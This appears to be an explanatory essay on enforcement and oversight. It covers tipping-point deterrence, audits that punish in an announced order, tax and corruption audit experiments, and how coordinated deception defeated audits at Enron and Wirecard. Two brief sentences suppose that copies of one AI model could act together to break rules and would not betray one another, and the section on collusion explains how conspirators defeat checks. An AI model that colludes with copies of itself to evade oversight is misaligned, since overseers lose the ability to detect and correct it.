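Kleiman illustrates this with 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 to park legally or park illegally for free in spaces reserved for shoppers. The fine is $30, and the only ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day.

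| Commuters parking illegally | Chance of a ticket | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $3 |
| 400 | 25% | $7.50 |
| 300 | 33% | $10 |
| 200 | 50% | $15 |
| 100 or fewer | 100% | $30 |

If everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is $3, so nobody has a reason to pay $10 to park legally. But a lone violator is sure to get a $30 ticket, so once everyone parks legally, nobody has a reason to stop. Both situations are stable with the same commuters, fine and ticket-writer. The tipping point is 300 violators. Illegal parking is cheaper above that number and spreads, while below it people gradually switch to paying.

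A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect. Four ticket-writers would raise the expected fine to $12 even if all 1,000 commuters broke the rule. As some commuters stopped breaking the rule, the risk to the rest would grow. Once fewer than 300 were still breaking it, one ticket-writer could deter them and the other three could move to another car park.

The good state becomes more fragile as the population grows. If the car park expands to 10,000 commuters but keeps one ticket-writer, a lone violator is still certain to get a ticket. But the tipping point remains 300 people, which is now 3% of commuters instead of 30%. A small disturbance, such as the payment machine breaking for a day, could start a lasting slide into illegal parking.

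### Punishing in an announced order

An enforcer stuck in the bad state may be able to escape it without extra staff. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) used game theory and computer simulations to show that concentrating sanctions on a few people at a time can tip a population into compliance with less punishment than spreading them at random.

Suppose 100 people are all breaking a rule and the enforcer can punish ten of them per period. Complying costs $10 and the penalty is $20, so each person will comply if the risk of punishment is at least 50%. If the enforcer spreads its punishments evenly, each person faces a risk of only 10%, so all 100 keep breaking the rule period after period.

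Now the enforcer numbers everyone from 1 to 100 and announces that it will punish the violators with the lowest numbers first. People 1 to 10 are certain to be punished if they violate, so they comply. That leaves all ten sanctions available for people 11 to 20, so they comply too. The same reasoning applies to each group up to person 100. If everyone follows it, they all comply at once and the enforcer never punishes anybody.

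The process is slower if people learn only from experience. The enforcer punishes the first ten people in the first period, the next ten in the second, and so on through the tenth period. By then it has imposed 100 sanctions, as many as if it had spread them evenly over the ten periods, but everyone now complies.

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman extends the argument from 100 people to any number. Chassang and colleagues proved that, in theory, being able to punish one person is enough to discipline a population of any size. The exponent for enforcement staff would then be 0. This is the strongest argument that a fixed body can govern a growing population. But the time required may still grow. If people have to learn from experience, ten sanctions per period would take 1,000 periods to make 10,000 people comply.

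### What the announced order depends on

The argument assumes that people believe the threat, that everyone can comply, that each person acts alone and that the enforcer sees every violation. It fails in different ways depending on which assumption is false.

Person 95 has to believe that the enforcer will keep its word and that the 94 people ahead will work out that they should comply. Chassang and colleagues tested this online with 800 participants in groups of ten. Each player owed 100 points and could settle early for 80 to 92. In each round, two players in each group were unable to settle, and the enforcer could audit two of those who had not settled. In theory, nearly everyone who could settle should have done so once they knew the order of audits, but 54% did, compared with 48% when the order was random. The share rose to 67% when the game also spared players the reasoning by showing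 them their current place in the queue after others had settled.

Warnings also have to be true. Kleiman argues that if 90% of commuters believed a warning about illegal parking, the original ticket-writer could ticket everyone who still parked illegally. But an enforcer that fails to punish as promised will have more trouble getting people to believe its next warning.

The second assumption matters most for scaling. Suppose 1% of people cannot comply, because they never received the notice or have no money. They will use up sanctions without being deterred. An enforcer with ten sanctions will run out after roughly the first 1,000 people in the order, because about ten of them cannot comply. Everyone further back can ignore the rule safely, whether the population is 10,000 or a million. Chassang and colleagues showed that, in a large population, getting everyone who can comply to do so requires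 capacity for more sanctions than there are people who can't. If those people are a fixed share of the population, the capacity required grows in proportion to the population, and the exponent goes back up from 0 to 1.

Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl (2023) found a similar limit in *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering*, a study prompted by minor traffic offences. Prague drops more than 100,000 such cases a year because the time limit for prosecuting them runs out. In their model, the city prosecutes offenders in a known order, but some people forget to pay their fines. Beyond a certain position in the queue, paying is no longer worthwhile, because so many people ahead are likely to have forgotten to pay.

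An enforcer can reduce the problem by choosing whom to pursue first. Chassang and colleagues calculated that it should start with people who are likely to be able to comply, owe a lot and are cheap to audit. People who will probably fail to comply whatever happens should come late, because pursuing them would use up the capacity that makes the threat credible to everyone else. *Costly Sanctions and the Treatment of Frequent Violators in Regulatory Settings* reports a related result for the US Clean Water Act. An additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when it is directed at infrequent violators, mainly because regulators seldom have to carry out the threat. An inspectorate that concentrates on the worst offenders may therefore deter fewer violations than it could.

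The third assumption is that people don't act together to break the rule. If all 100 people in the earlier example agreed to break it and share the ten penalties, each would pay $2 instead of the $10 it costs to comply. But the ten people penalised would have to trust the other 90 to repay them, and each of the 90 could save $2 by refusing. Sychrovsky and colleagues proved that in their queue, at least one member of any such pact that costs its members something would do better by leaving. Criminal gangs and cartels can sometimes enforce their pacts, and copies of one AI model might act together without a pact.

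### When violations are hidden

An illegally parked car is easy to see, but Kleiman warns that for offences that are hard to observe, such as drunk driving, the cost of surveillance may remain high even after most people comply. An announced order also cannot make up for poor detection. In the example with 100 people, if the enforcer notices only 40% of violations, the first person in the order faces an expected penalty of $8. Complying costs $10, so even that person has no reason to comply.

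Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied hidden violations in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Their "agents" are people who claim a benefit and may get more by exaggerating their need. An auditor with a limited budget announces how it will choose which claims to check. The claimants then settle into whichever stable pattern of claims is worst for the auditor.

Suppose people are entitled to $100, $200 or $300, and the penalty for falsely claiming $300 is $500. If everyone claims $300 and the auditor can check 20% of claims, a false claim is worth 300 − 0.2 × 500 = $200 on average. Someone entitled to $200 gains nothing by being honest, and someone entitled to $100 is better off lying. Das and colleagues proved that at or below this budget, no way of choosing the audits can rule out a state in which everybody claims the maximum. The critical budget is:

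audits = number of claimants × (top benefit − next benefit) / penalty for a false top claim

This means 200 audits for 1,000 claimants and 200,000 for a million. Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits, but that number still grows in proportion to the number of claimants.

Above the critical budget, the auditor can do much better by responding to the claims it receives. If more people claim $300 than are entitled to it, the auditor spends the whole budget on those claims. The chance of an audit then exceeds 20%, so a false claim for $300 is worth less than an unaudited claim for $200, and the excess claims cannot last. By responding similarly to other unwanted patterns, the auditor can make the best pattern its budget allows the only stable one, though that pattern may still include some false claims. The method works only if the auditor knows how many people are entitled to each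 amount and every audit of a false claim exposes it. Das and colleagues leave open what happens when an audit sometimes misses a false claim.

The budget has to grow here because the auditor cannot tell whether a claim is honest without checking it, so audits of honest people also use up capacity. A ticket-writer, by contrast, uses tickets only on violators, so if nobody in the front row of a car park is parked illegally, all 100 tickets are still available for the rows behind.

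## What have experiments with audits found?

Audits change behaviour in most experiments, but usually modestly. A past audit reduced corruption in Brazilian municipalities by 8%, for example, and a random inspection reduced injuries at Californian workplaces by 9%. Effects of this size can't explain why most people pay their taxes in a country that audits fewer than one return in a hundred. Much of the reason is that employers and banks also report people's income, so the tax authority can check most of a return without an audit.

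### Income that employers and banks report

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest.

Employers, banks and other third parties reported 95% of all income. The auditors found that people had evaded tax on 0.3% of that income and on 37% of the income they reported themselves. Overall evasion was only around 2%, and almost nine-tenths of it came from the 5% of income that third parties had not reported.

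Third-party reporting lets a tax authority compare two accounts of the same payment. An American employer reports each worker's wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose computers check the employer's record against the worker's tax return. If the two differ, the IRS contacts the worker. To hide a wage, the worker would need the employer's help, and the employer has a reason to refuse because it deducts wages from its own taxable profit.

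The IRS estimates that Americans misreport far more of their income when nobody else reports it:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report it and withhold the tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Others report it but do not withhold the tax | 6% |
| Others report little or nothing, as with many one-person businesses | 55% |

The audit rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk of getting caught. Suppose matching exposes a hidden payment with probability *m*, the tax authority audits a share *a* of returns, and an audit finds the payment with probability *q*. Then:

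detection probability = m + (1 − m) × a × q

If the audit rate is 0.4% and an audit finds hidden income 80% of the time, someone whose income nobody else reports has a 0.3% chance of getting caught. If matching exposes 95% of hidden wages, a wage earner who hides wages has a 95% chance. Doubling the audit rate raises the first figure to 0.6% and leaves the second almost unchanged. Underpaying becomes unprofitable in the US when the chance of getting caught reaches roughly 83%, which is possible with matching but not with any realistic audit rate alone.

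*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, an NBER research summary, reports the economists' conclusion that low evasion has more to do with third-party reports of income than with moral reluctance to cheat. But reluctance probably matters too, because people who cared only about money and knew how rare audits are would declare almost none of the income that nobody else reports. Danes declared 63% of it, and Americans declare nearly half.

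Third-party reporting is a very large form of delegated oversight. The IRS received 4.47 billion reports from third parties in the 2025 financial year, or about 27 for every individual tax return, according to TimeTrex's *IRS Data Book*. The number of reports grows with the number of jobs and bank accounts, but employers and banks do most of the work, and computers do much of the rest. The IRS closed 987,460 cases that began with a mismatch between a return and a third party's report, about twice the 497,621 audits it closed, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. Audits led the IRS to recommend an average of about $54,000 in extra tax per case, compared with $6,000 for mismatches.

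### Letters that threaten an audit

The Danish experiment also tested whether the prospect of an audit changes what people report. In its second year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people, some of whom it had audited the year before. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income, and that letters giving a higher probability of an audit raised it more. Being audited also substantially raised the income people reported the following year. The economists attribute this to the audit changing people's beliefs about their chance of getting caught.

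An earlier experiment in Minnesota had more mixed results. In 1995, letters warned 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that their next returns would be "closely examined". *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) found that the letters led people with low and middle incomes to report more income than a comparison group that received no letters. The later version of the study, *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, reports a much stronger effect among people with more opportunity to evade. Among people who had no business or farm income and did not pay estimated tax in instalments, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the Danish findings, since a threatened audit adds little risk for someone whose employer has already reported all their income.

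Among people with high incomes, by contrast, reported income fell sharply relative to the comparison group. Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. If the auditor is likely to settle for a figure between the reported income and the true one, a taxpayer who expects an audit has a reason to report a low figure. The deterrence formula leaves this out because it assumes that an audit reveals true income.

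Both experiments tracked what people reported after receiving a letter, which is only indirect evidence of their honesty. Some of the rise in reported income could have come from nervous people overpaying, but the effect was concentrated among those who could evade, so overpayment probably doesn't explain most of it.

Warning some people that they will be audited can also reveal to everyone else that they won't be. In a laboratory experiment on taxpaying, people who knew they would be audited complied more, but people who knew they wouldn't be audited complied less, and overall compliance fell. A tax authority that wants to deter everyone needs to keep people somewhat unsure whom it will audit.

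### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In about half of them, chosen at random, the villagers in charge learned that government auditors would definitely check their project. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced theft substantially but did not eliminate it.

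Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors, who came from an agency that many people considered corrupt. He had engineers independently estimate the quantity and price of everything that went into each road, and calculated the missing money by subtracting their total from what the village said it had spent.

When villages knew their road projects would be audited, missing spending fell by eight percentage points. *Controlling Corruption*, a summary of the study, reports that corruption normally took more than 20% of reported budgets. At least 12% therefore probably went missing even when an audit was certain. The improvement came from villages putting more materials into their roads, while the prices they reported did not change. Olken's working paper concludes that the audits saved more than they cost.

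Olken also tried to involve more villagers in monitoring. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, so its overall effect was limited. This may be because workers know when they haven't been paid, but few people can tell how much gravel lies under a finished road.

Auditing every project took 25 times as many audits as auditing 4% of them. The experiment compared only these two rates, so it does not show whether auditing 20% or 30% of projects would have achieved most of the benefit.

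### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, it carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Because the lottery picked some places more than once, economists could compare corruption in places that had already been audited with corruption in places that had not.

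Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. This is a smaller effect than Olken's eight percentage points. If 25% of spending goes missing, a fall of eight percentage points reduces that to 17%, but a fall of 8% only to 23%.

A past audit also made later legal action 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' choices to explain the fall in corruption, and attributed most of it to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election. That explanation depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8% estimate comes directly from the lottery.

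The 8% probably understates the programme's effect. Every municipality in the lottery, including those in the comparison group, knew it might be drawn next. If that possibility made all of them more honest, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. Measuring the full effect would require a comparison with similar municipalities that had no lottery.

### Workplace inspections in California

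California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this random selection to measure the effects of inspections. It matched 409 inspected workplaces to 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but did not.

The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress. If both figures are right, the average cost per injury also fell by nearly a fifth, so inspections may have prevented more of the serious injuries. But a few expensive claims can greatly change total costs, so the 26% is harder to rely on in a sample of this size. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or made businesses more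 likely to close.

The same three economists later found a similar effect, a 9% reduction in serious injuries, in the federal inspection lottery, which covered far more workplaces. In Gujarat, however, the extra pollution inspections barely improved compliance, so the effect of an inspection depends on where inspectors go and what happens when they find a problem.

### What an audit returns, and for how long

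A tax audit can bring in money twice, first from the return the auditor examines and then from the taxpayer's later returns:

return per dollar = (tax recovered + later change in tax paid) / cost of the audit

Suppose an audit costs $1,000 and recovers $2,000, and the taxpayer then pays an extra $500 a year for four years. The audit returns $2 per dollar spent at first and $4 after four years. An agency that counts only the first payment would carry out too few audits.

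The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* reports that most estimates suggest extra spending on American tax enforcement would raise more than twice what it costs. That figure covers enforcement spending in general, and particular audits can return much more or less. An agency that expands its audits may also get less from the additional ones if it has already picked the most promising cases.

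An audit can reduce later compliance. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, ran a laboratory experiment in which audits detected different shares of the income people had hidden. People complied more after an audit that found most of it and less after one that missed most of it. They apparently learned from ineffective audits that hiding income works. People who were already fairly compliant reacted most strongly, so the effect on determined evaders may be smaller.

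The field experiments only partly show how long the effects of an audit last. Danish tax audits still affected taxpayers' reports a year later. Workplaces chosen in the federal inspection lottery had fewer injuries on average over the next five years, although that average could hide an effect that fades. Effects may last longer in workplaces because a machine guard, once installed, keeps workers safer without further deterrence, whereas taxpayers decide each year whether to report honestly.

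### American tax audits after the staff cuts

The US has recently reduced its tax auditing sharply. The IRS's examination and collection staff fell by 36%, from 27,217 at the end of the 2024 financial year to 17,517 by 10 January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. TIGTA is the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS.

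About a third of IRS revenue agents, who audit the financial records of people and businesses, left in the year to January 2026, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). The IRS replaced some of the staff who left, but nearly all the recruits TIGTA describes were hired to help taxpayers by phone.

The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in the 2025 financial year than the year before, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000. The rounded counts in Taxgirl (2026) imply a smaller overall fall of 21%, from about 387,000 to 307,000. The division that handles small businesses and the self-employed, whose income is often the hardest to check by matching, started no new audits from March to September 2025. Audit revenue fell 35% to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

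Even before most of these cuts could have had an effect, audits were rare except among the very rich. These are the official rates for 2021 returns, the latest year for which the IRS's normal time limit has passed:

| Reported income | Share of returns audited |
|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 6.6% |

By the end of September 2025, the IRS had audited 0.36% of all individual returns for 2015 to 2023, according to *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, which a tax law firm compiled from official data. That share may rise slightly as the agency audits more of the recent returns.

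Total tax payments nevertheless reached a record $5.3 trillion in the 2025 financial year. This does not show that the cuts were harmless. Audit revenue was only about 0.1% of the total, so even a large fall in it barely affects the total. Tax payments also rise with incomes, and many people made their 2025 payments before they could have noticed that audits were becoming rarer. TIGTA expects the effects to become clearer over time.

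The figures that could show a change in honesty are also late. The IRS estimates the "tax gap", the tax that people owe but don't pay on time. Its latest projection, for 2022, is a gap of $696 billion, with 85% of the tax owed paid on time. The IRS had still not published the update due in autumn 2025 when Barry Johnson wrote *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The head of the agency has told Congress that he is reviewing the method.

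An update might not settle the matter either. The IRS (2024) described the 85% rate as steady, but it had calculated the rate largely by projecting forward the behaviour found in audits of 2014 to 2016 returns. If people had become less honest since then, the projection would have missed most of the change.

### What random audits miss

A random audit can measure only the violations that auditors are able to recognise:

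measured rate = true rate × share of violations that auditors recognise

If auditors find that a group hid 0.6% of its income, they may have found everything it hid, or the group may have hidden 6% and the auditors recognised only a tenth of it. Auditing a larger sample makes the 0.6% estimate more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right.

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, found strong evidence that the second explanation applies to the richest Americans. They examined 105,167 random audits of returns for 2006 to 2013. Auditors found about 4% to 5% of income unreported across most of the income distribution, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01%.

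The researchers compared the random audits with the IRS's ordinary audits, which target people it already suspects. Each year the ordinary audits reached about 17% of the top 0.01% and found an average of $967 million in unpaid tax. That would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed even if everyone else in it had been honest, whereas the random audits implied that less than 0.05% went unpaid. Sampling error might explain the gap under that extreme assumption, but if the ordinary audits found half of the group's evasion or less, the random audits must have missed a great deal.

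Foreign bank accounts were one thing random audits tended to miss. In 2008 the US government began taking legal action against foreign banks, which handed over customer records. From 2009 it also ran a disclosure programme that let people pay penalties and avoid criminal prosecution. Of the people who then disclosed accounts in tax havens for the first time, 41 had already been through a random audit that covered foreign accounts. The auditors had flagged fewer than five of them. They had also flagged fewer than five of 98 people who later joined the disclosure programme. These samples are small, but the people in them had probably been evading tax when the auditors examined their returns.

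Random audits of individuals also missed much of the income that private businesses failed to report. Many wealthy Americans own "pass-through" businesses, whose profits count as the owners' personal income. When an owner was randomly audited, the auditor usually did not check whether the business had reported its profits correctly. A smaller programme audited a sample of these businesses directly and found that they had failed to report about 20% of their net income, five times the unreported pass-through income that the audits of individuals had detected.

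The IRS adjusts its estimates of unreported income for what auditors miss. Some auditors find more than others, so statisticians can estimate what the less successful ones overlooked. Auditors found that people had failed to report 4% of all income, while the adjusted official estimate for the period was 11%. But comparing auditors with one another is a poor way to discover evasion that almost none of them had the time, records or training to find.

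Guyton and colleagues applied their own correction, adding estimates of hidden offshore and business income. Based on random audits alone, the richest 1% accounted for 11.4% of all unreported income. The correction raised their share to between 20% and 44%, depending on the assumptions, but raised total unreported income by only 11% to 29%. The official figures may therefore give roughly the right total for the income Americans hide but badly misstate who hides it.

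The range is wide because there is little direct evidence on how much offshore income people hid, and because the line between evasion and legal avoidance is unclear in some schemes. The findings cover audit methods used from 2006 to 2013, before foreign banks had to report Americans' accounts to the IRS. Guyton and colleagues stress that random audits could detect more with different procedures.

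The richest taxpayers are hard to check partly because fewer independent reports cover their income. Wages and pensions make up about 90% of income for the bottom 99%, while the top 0.01% receive about two-thirds of theirs from private businesses, capital gains and similar sources. A pass-through business reports each owner's share of its income to the IRS, but an owner who controls the business may also control the report.

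Rich people can also afford better concealment. Guyton and colleagues extend Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion by letting people pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. A scheme that costs $50,000 in legal fees isn't worthwhile for someone hiding $5,000 of tax, but may be for someone hiding $1 million. Such schemes become more attractive as ordinary audits become more common. If the IRS did more of these audits without improving its auditors' ability to detect concealment, it might push some of the richest evaders into schemes that the audits miss.

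## Why do auditors miss coordinated deception?

Auditors judge a company's accounts mainly by documents and what other people confirm. If managers and outsiders agree on the same lie, the documents match and the people confirm each other's accounts, so checking more of them does not help. Enron and Wirecard are the best-known cases, although in both the auditors also passed over warnings they could have followed up.

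### How a financial audit works

Outside auditors aim for "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to affect an investor's decisions.

Auditors first decide how large a mistake in the accounts must be to matter. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, so for a company that earns €100 million before tax, the threshold is €5 million. A €20,000 mistake then matters only if many others like it add up to that amount.

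Next, the auditors study the company's internal controls. For example, one employee may order goods, a second confirm that they arrived and a third pay the supplier. The auditors test whether staff follow these procedures. If staff do, the auditors can examine fewer transactions.

Auditors then draw a sample of transactions, often in a way that gives every euro the same chance of selection, so a large invoice is more likely to be picked than a small one. If the company's records show that customers owe it €200 million, and false invoices make up €5 million of that, about 120 draws give a 95% chance of picking at least one false invoice. The auditors compare each invoice they pick with the order, the delivery note and the payment.

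For the most important balances, auditors also write to the company's bank and some of its customers, who should reply directly to the auditors. A reply that passes through the company is weaker evidence because someone there could alter it.

Auditors plan this work with a simple formula, the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditors' tests then miss it. If these are 50%, 20% and 30%, the auditors have a 3% chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong.

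### How collusion defeats the checks

The 3% figure holds only if the controls and the auditors' tests still work when somebody cheats. Having different employees order, receive and pay for goods stops a lone thief, but it does nothing if all three are in on the theft or a senior manager orders them to cooperate. Control risk is then 100%. If the conspirators can also forge the paperwork and have an accomplice answer the auditors' letters, detection risk approaches 100% too. The audit risk in the example rises from 3% to about 50%, and the auditors cannot tell this from their own files.

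A larger sample helps little against coordinated deception. If an auditor has a 10% chance of recognising any one forged invoice, and those chances are independent, examining 50 forgeries gives a 99.5% chance of recognising at least one. But if one skilled forger made them all and one accomplice vouches for them all, the auditor will tend to recognise all of them or none. If the result is always all or none, the chance of detection stays at 10% however many forgeries the auditor examines.

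Real forgers sometimes make mistakes, so most cases fall between these extremes. Still, an auditor usually learns more from one source the conspirators don't control than from another hundred documents they do control.

### Enron

Enron, an energy company that reported revenue of about $100 billion for 2000, moved debts and poor investments into separate legal entities. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up many of them. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if independent investors controlled it and supplied at least 3% of its capital.

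Some of the entities did not meet even that low standard. One, Chewco, had too little genuine outside capital because an Enron partnership had put up $6.6 million in cash, under a side agreement, to protect the lender that supplied the capital. The head of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, told Congress that Enron had not shown his firm that agreement.

Andersen knew much more about other deals. Enron's board had twice waived its conflict-of-interest rules so that Fastow could run partnerships that traded with Enron, and he made at least $30 million from them. Other entities, called the Raptors, were supposed to cover Enron's losses on its investments, but they relied largely on Enron's own shares to do so. When the investments and the shares both fell, the Raptors could not cover the losses. A committee of Enron's directors later found that the Raptors had helped to inflate profits by almost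 $1 billion in just over a year.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen also charged $5.7 million over several years for advice on the Chewco deal and Fastow's partnerships, which it then had to audit. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that fees might reach $100 million a year. One of the firm's internal experts had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in March, after Enron complained, Andersen removed that expert from Enron's work.

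In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay referred her concerns to a law firm that had worked on some of the deals, and agreed that the firm would not re-examine the accounting. The lawyers saw no need for a wider investigation.

On 16 October, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and soon afterwards disclosed a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. In November it corrected its accounts back to 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Lay and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, in 2006. Lay died before sentencing, and Skilling left custody in 2019 after a court reduced his sentence from 24 years to 14. Fastow pleaded guilty and received six years.

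Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors and banned them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, required chief executives to certify the accounts personally, and protected employees who report fraud. These rules deal mainly with auditors who have reasons not to object, and do less to help an auditor whom everyone is deceiving.

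### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, was worth more than Deutsche Bank at its height, according to eNCA's *Huge Wirecard fraud trial opens in Germany*. Wirecard reported that much of its profit came from partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments for it in Asia. It said a trustee held its share of the proceeds in accounts on its behalf.

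This arrangement put the trustee between the auditors and the bank. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that, for the years 2016 to 2018, EY had not asked the bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard, so each year's confirmation depended on the word of the same few people.

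Wirecard's own lawyers had found signs of forgery by 2018. Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore, started an internal inquiry that managers stifled. He left, and his documents reached the Financial Times, which in January 2019 reported suspected forgery and false accounting in Wirecard's Asian business.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, treated the reports as a possible attack on Wirecard's share price. In February 2019 it banned new short positions in the company (bets that its shares would fall) for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

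BaFin also asked for a check of Wirecard's accounts, but German law gave that job first to the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body with about 15 staff for more than 500 listed companies. The panel relied on companies to cooperate and could not search their offices. It reportedly gave the Wirecard case to a single examiner, and the check was still unfinished 16 months later.

In October 2019, after the Financial Times published more documents, Wirecard hired EY's rival KPMG for a special audit to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business had existed from 2016 to 2018. The partners had not cooperated fully, and KPMG lacked reliable bank evidence for about €1 billion supposedly held by the trustee. Unlike EY in earlier years, KPMG did not accept the substitutes it was offered for bank evidence.

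By then the money had supposedly moved to a new trustee and two banks in the Philippines and grown to €1.9 billion, roughly a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. In June 2020, before signing off the 2019 accounts, EY asked the banks' head offices for confirmation. Both banks said that the documents were forgeries and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June. The €1.9 billion did not exist (Baker McKenzie, *Germany Wirecard board members liable for EUR 140 million*, 2025).

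The criminal trial of the former chief executive, Markus Braun, began in Munich in December 2022 and had lasted 298 court days by early December 2026. Braun says the partner business was real and others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. The presiding judge said in September that the court had found no sign of the business or the theft, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Oliver Bellenhaus, one of Braun's two co-defendants, has largely confirmed the charges. Prosecutors are due to make their closing speech on 10 December and the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, but further delays are possible, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*.

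Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's second-in-command, fled to Russia shortly before the collapse, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026). Singapore has moved faster than Germany. Its courts convicted a man who had vouched for the missing sums and jailed two Wirecard finance staff for 21 and ten months, according to European Business Magazine's *Wirecard Executives Handed Record Prison Sentences*.

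In a 2024 civil case, a Munich court ordered former board members to pay €140 million in damages. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*.

Germany's audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients among listed companies and other public-interest firms. The government replaced BaFin's president in 2021, and BaFin took over the enforcement panel's work at the start of 2022, with stronger powers to investigate.

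The decisive check was to contact two banks through a channel that Wirecard and its trustee did not control. That needed very few people, although more staff would have helped the panel.

### Who uncovers fraud

Two famous failures can't show how often auditors catch fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed it first.

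| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the fraud at Enron. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote her warning when the scandal was already under way, and she sent it to Kenneth Lay, the company's chairman, not to the public.

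The table understates what auditors achieve because it counts only scandals. It omits cases where an auditor made a company correct its figures before publication, or where a manager stayed honest for fear of the audit. The first source of a story is also hard to identify, and Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the other sources.

Employees come first partly because they learn about fraud through their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. Yet speaking up often harms their careers. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Auditors who exposed a fraud were also more likely to lose the client.

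Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under an American law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered, and the successful claimants in the study collected $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry but only 14% elsewhere. By contrast, the researchers found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's job protection for whistleblowers had any effect.

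Collusive fraud is especially vulnerable to insiders because each additional conspirator is another person who may talk. If each of ten people independently has a 5% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. Copies of one AI model may be too similar to provide this protection.

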